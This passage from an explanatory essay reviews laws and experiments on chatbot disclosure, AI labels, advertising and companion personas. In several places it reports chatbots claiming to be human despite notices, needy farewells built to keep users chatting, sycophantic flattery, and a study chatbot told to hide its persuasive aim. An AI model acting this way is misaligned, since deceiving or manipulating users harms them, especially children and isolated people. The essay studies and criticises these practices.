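| Recommends an upgrade or a sponsor's product as a friend | Left to general consumer law | Company must label advertisements and take reasonable measures against purchases framed as necessary for the relationship | Posing as a friend banned, but no specific rule on advertising |

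California also bars companies from targeting advertisements using personal information that a child reveals in a chat, but a company can still show an advertisement for running shoes to a child who has just said they want some.

The most effective farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", might fall outside New York's long list because it doesn't flatter the child, claim a relationship or make much of an emotional appeal. California's shorter phrase about discouraging breaks fits it better.

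## Does telling users that they are talking to a machine protect them?

For adults, the state laws on companion chatbots mostly require notices, and the AI Act requires one from nearly every chatbot that the public can use. A notice costs little and doesn't require companies to change the persona, so it appeals to both legislators and companies. Whether it helps depends on whether users learn something new from it.

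A company could disclose four different things, and the law treats them very differently.

| What the company discloses | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is a machine | AI Act, Article 50(1), since 2 August 2026 | Twelve state companion chatbot laws, nine of them from 2027 |
| A message is advertising | UCPD and e-commerce law | Section 5 and state consumer laws; also California's SB 1119 for minors, from July 2027 |
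| What the company tuned the persona to achieve | No general duty | No general duty |
| How much time or money the user has spent | No general duty | No general duty, though California requires break reminders for minors |

A few EU rules almost require a company to disclose what it tuned a persona to do. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, a company whose chatbot ranks offers must disclose the main factors behind the ranking. The UCPD's rule on hidden commercial intent might also apply if a company kept the line "I'm lonely without you" because it reduced cancellations. But a court would first have to treat the line as commercial, and no rule expressly requires companies to disclose what they rewarded in training.

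Rules on time and money are even more limited. China's December 2025 draft would have required companies to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, but this reminder would not give them a running total. A total could be useful because small purchases are easy to lose track of. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* mentions a man whose wife discovered he had spent $10,000 on extras in a virtual-girlfriend app.

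### What Article 50 requires

Under Article 50(1), a provider must design its chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system no later than their first interaction with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) provides the most detailed interpretation but does not bind courts. The Commission says that it is not enough to include a line in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant", or state only that the system "uses LLMs".

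A provider need not give notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are interacting with a machine. The Commission limits this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". Its examples include a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A provider can't use the exception if children, older people or others to whom this may be less obvious could use the service. Providers of companion apps and general assistants open to the public therefore have to give notice, even if nearly all their users don't need it.

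One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission thinks periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" in riskier settings, such as AI companions, because users may become attached to or dependent on them. It sets no interval for the reminders and warns that people stop noticing a banner they see too often. The chatbot must also say that it is an AI when a user asks or seems confused about it.

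The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Under Recital 137 of the Act, complying with Article 50 does not make a persona lawful, so a company accused of manipulation can't defend itself by pointing to the label.

### The timed reminders in New York and California

New York's 2025 law requires a notice, at least every three hours, that the user is not talking to a human. Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media at Michigan State University, says in Higley's *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (2026) that the reminder must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". That statement would protect users more than an AI label, because it contradicts a persona's claim to miss them.

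California's SB 243 requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person might otherwise take the chatbot for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that the chatbot is artificial and that it is time for a break. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, so this reminder may disappear in January 2027.

The average Character.AI user spends about an hour and a half a day on the service, so most people would rarely see a second notice if reminders came every three hours. The reminders would mainly reach the heaviest users.

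### Characters that still say they are human

A notice on the screen does not stop a character from contradicting it. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking chatbots on five services in early November 2026 whether they were human. One Character.AI character answered "Yes, I am", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, claimed to feel pain and joy. A Nastia character said it was "fully flesh and blood", though another on the same app said it was "not quite human". A Nomi character said it thought it was human, then said it couldn't tell whether it was an AI. A Kindroid character claimed to have been born human. Only Pi answered plainly that it was an AI.

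A handful of conversations in a law scholar's blog post can't show how often chatbots give such answers. Some of the answers were part of a fiction, and anyone who opens a chat with Oscar Wilde presumably knows that he is dead. "Flesh and blood" is harder to excuse from a character that has given no hint of role-play. The quotations also don't show what notices the apps displayed around the chat. If a user in the EU got the same answers, the company could argue that a permanent banner had already disclosed that the user was talking to a machine. An authority could reply that the Commission expects disclosure when a user asks, and that the chatbot instead denied being a machine.

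Washington's rule against express claims to be human adds protection beyond a notice, as the case of the 76-year-old man and the Meta chatbot illustrates. Reuters reported that a warning about AI-generated messages appeared at the top of the chat, but the character's first few texts pushed it off the screen.

### Does an AI label weaken persuasion?

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had. The rest saw no authorship label. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of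 error of just under 2 points.

People noticed the label, since almost 95% of those who saw it believed that an AI was the author, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. It therefore changed who people thought had written the argument, but not how they judged it. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI. Older people were less persuaded when the label named an AI than when it named a human, so the average may hide some real effects. The data are from 2024.

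*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the same idea in live conversations in the last week of July 2026. Its 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. A third got no disclosure. Another third saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it, modelled on the logic of Article 50. The chatbot moved the unlabelled group's views by 12.6 points and the labelled group's by 13.1. The researchers could rule out a labelling effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was.

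Between 98% and 99% of people in every group, labelled or not, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

That can't be the whole explanation, because in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment the label told many people something new and still made no difference. The quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, but if AI generated a picture of an event, that is a reason to doubt the event happened. Labels do work better on such images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warnings on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments.

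Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot is more persuasive when people think it is human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories even when they took it for a person, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe the effect as similar either way. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that in a study of 554 people by Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, beliefs about COVID-19 fell further among those who thought they were talking to a human. If that is right, labelling a chatbot as a machine can make it less persuasive, even when it is giving accurate corrections.

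### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

The remaining third of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants saw the AI label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. The chatbot moved them by 6.3 points, about half as far as it moved the others. They argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. They wrote slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure and didn't leave sooner.

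A much vaguer warning had a similar effect in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read, before talking to a chatbot, that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. On average, their views changed 48% less as a result. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no significant difference. The estimates from that experiment are imprecise, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from making people wary.

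In absolute terms the effect was about 2 points out of 100, because conversations without a warning moved people by only about 8. The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, however, messages about bias slightly lowered general trust in chatbots and made people less willing to have such a conversation again. A warning would have a drawback if it discouraged people from asking a chatbot about a rash or a tax form.

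These results are good evidence for disclosing aims, but they come from politics, and people read the warning minutes before a single conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect may fade as people get used to the notice. People who know that a chatbot is designed to change their mind can also look for holes in its argument, but a persona can influence them with messages like "I miss you", which contain no argument to examine.

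The closest evidence on personas is De Freitas and colleagues' farewell research, in which curiosity was less effective at keeping people chatting if they sensed manipulation. A notice such as "we use this message because it keeps people chatting" might therefore protect users. A company would probably rather drop the message than show that notice beside it. After seeing the instructions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants thought worse of the campaign's methods and were more willing to support penalties against the campaign. A duty to disclose could therefore change personas by embarrassing companies, even if few users read the notice.

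Such a duty would need careful wording. OpenAI did not set out to make GPT-4o flattering, so an honest statement of its aims would not have mentioned the flattery. A duty to disclose the company's test results, such as the finding that people came back more often, would have revealed more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that a company can misreport its purpose, and they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

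### Labels on advertisements and sales calls

The best-known evidence that disclosure changes buying is a 2019 paper, *Machines vs. Humans*, in which Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to get a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not say it was a machine, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers thought the chatbot knew less and cared less, and they became curt and ended the calls sooner.

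Those customers had no reason to expect a machine when they answered the phone, so the disclosure corrected a real mistake. They also had much less experience with capable chatbots than people have now, and even then, experience with AI reduced the effect of disclosure. The result is weak evidence about people who open ChatGPT on purpose, but it supports a strict disclosure rule for chatbots that phone or message people uninvited.

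In the e-book experiment, everyone who used a chatbot knew it was one, and adding a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no statistically clear difference to how many people chose a sponsored book. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 1, so the warning and labels may have helped somewhat, but even a 12-point fall would leave most of the persuasive effect in place.

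The problem seems to be that many users don't notice the persuasion or the disclosure. When the chatbot made an open sales pitch without labels, Salvi and colleagues found that only 22% of people reported any bias, though those who noticed it were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. Earlier, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a sponsorship notice in a chatbot's answers, modelled on the one in Google's search advertisements. Of the 60 people who had the notice, 29 neither noticed nor clicked on it. Some of the study's participants realised for themselves that the chatbot was advertising and asked it to stop, and one accused it of being a paid spokesbot.

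*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* goes further than a label and proposes keeping commercial and non-commercial conversation separate. A companion app could still carry advertisements, but the character would not deliver them while the user talked about a bad day. This would make the commercial purpose visible without relying on a small label that half the users overlook. Users would also no longer hear the sales pitch from a character they see as a friend, though nobody has measured how much more persuasive that makes it.

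### Does sympathy from a machine feel like less?

An AI label might also protect people by making the chatbot's affection feel hollow. Some evidence for this comes from single messages. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice labeled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". They rated the "human" advice 0.27 standard deviations more empathic than the "AI" advice, and more reliable by about the same amount. The "human + AI" label lowered the ratings just as much as the "AI" label.

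*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises an experiment in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did. The AI replies lost that advantage when people believed an AI had written them, and the two did equally well when labelled accurately. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a later study in which an AI wrote all the replies. People also rated those replies as more empathic when they were labelled as written by a human.

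Labelling makes a machine's replies less comforting, but they still comfort people about as well as a person's do. These experiments also compare people who think they are reading a human's words with people who know they aren't. Replika subscribers know from the first day that they are talking to a machine, so they learn nothing new from another label.

### Users who already know

Knowing that a chatbot is a machine does not reliably prevent attachment. When Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple conversational program, in the 1960s, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* points out that she knew it was a program. In the 1990s, researchers found that people treated computers socially despite knowing they were machines. Everyone in the MIT and OpenAI trial knew they were using ChatGPT, and some still showed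 dependence.

An AI notice, then, tells most attached users something they already know. They may be wrong about other things, such as why the character pleads when they leave, whether it has feelings, or how many hours they spent with it last month. Only the New York wording that Campos-Castillo describes addresses one of these.

Some users, however, may not keep in mind that they are talking to a machine, including small children, people with dementia and people in a delusional state. Garcia alleged that her son believed Character.AI's characters were real. Someone can also know the fact during the day and lose sight of it late at night. The Commission's case for reminders rests on such users, and a survey of healthy adults doesn't refute it.

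### Could reminders make things worse?

Linnea Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot may not protect them and could even harm them. Their opinion paper appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

People confide in chatbots partly because they think a machine won't judge them or gossip. Reminding them that it is a machine may therefore encourage them to reveal more, and revealing intimate things tends to deepen attachment. The reminder may also hurt users who get real support from a companion but are sad that it isn't human, because a recurring notice brings that sadness back. The most serious worry is about isolated people who feel they have nobody else. Campos-Castillo fears that telling them their one companion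 can't be reached in this reality might increase suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to "join" it. She cites press reports on two teenagers who died, both of whom had written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community about moving to other realities.

The support for these steps is uneven. It is well established that attached users know they are talking to a machine, and decades of research link self-disclosure to closeness, but nobody seems to have shown that a reminder sets off these steps. The fear about suicide rests on a few cases, and Campos-Castillo herself says it is unclear whether the community led to risky chatbot use or outside stress caused both. The paper recommends research into the wording and timing of reminders, and it doesn't claim that every reminder does harm.

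Someone can accept most of this and still defend some reminders. If a notice distresses a user because it contradicts the character's claims, those claims are partly to blame, and the notice would be less of a shock if the company stopped its persona from claiming to be alive. A reminder can also include more useful information than the fact that the chatbot is a machine, such as how long the user has been chatting or where to find a person to talk to. A company that can detect talk of self-harm, as the state laws require, can hold back a blunt "I am not human" at that moment and offer help instead.

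New York's fixed interval allows little of that judgment. Its reminders mostly reach the heaviest users, who probably include both the people who most need an interruption and the people it could hurt most. The Commission's approach leaves the timing to the company, which is safer for a distressed user but harder to enforce.

Several of the claims on both sides appear to have no published experiment behind them:

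- that timed reminders reduce attachment or dependence over weeks or months
- that they increase self-disclosure, distress or suicidal thoughts among isolated users
- that telling users what a company tuned a persona to achieve makes it easier for them to leave
- that showing companion users their hours or spending changes either
- that an advertising label works when the seller is a character the user has known for a year.

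Testing the first would not be difficult. Kirk and colleagues had about 2,000 people talk to a chatbot for a month, and a similar trial could randomly assign the reminders as well as the warmth. A trial of the effect on suicidal users would be much harder to justify.

### Notices compared with changing the persona

A notice that the chatbot is a machine is still worth having. It protects people who would otherwise think they were talking to a human, and takes everyone else only a second or two to read. It is also easy to enforce, because an investigator can open an app, look for the notice and ask the character whether it is human, without having to prove undue influence, significant harm or a changed decision. Advertising labels are also easy to check, and in the e-book experiment they did help people to spot the promoted books.

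The evidence for changing what the persona does is much more direct. When De Freitas and colleagues' chatbot gave a neutral goodbye instead of a needy one, people sent about a quarter as many further messages. When Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot colder, people were less sad at the end of conversations. Neither result proves that users were better off, but both come from randomised tests of the remedy itself, and there is no comparable test of timed reminders.

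Changing the default, unlike adding a notice, can also take away something users want. Many adults want a companion that says it missed them, and for them it seems about right to state clearly that the companion has no feelings and then let them carry on. Few people are likely to want a character that begs when they try to cancel, so users would lose very little if the plea were removed. A notice helps least with constant agreement. A user who reads "this assistant may flatter you" still can't tell which of its answers about their medication are flattery, and the company is in a far better position to fix that.
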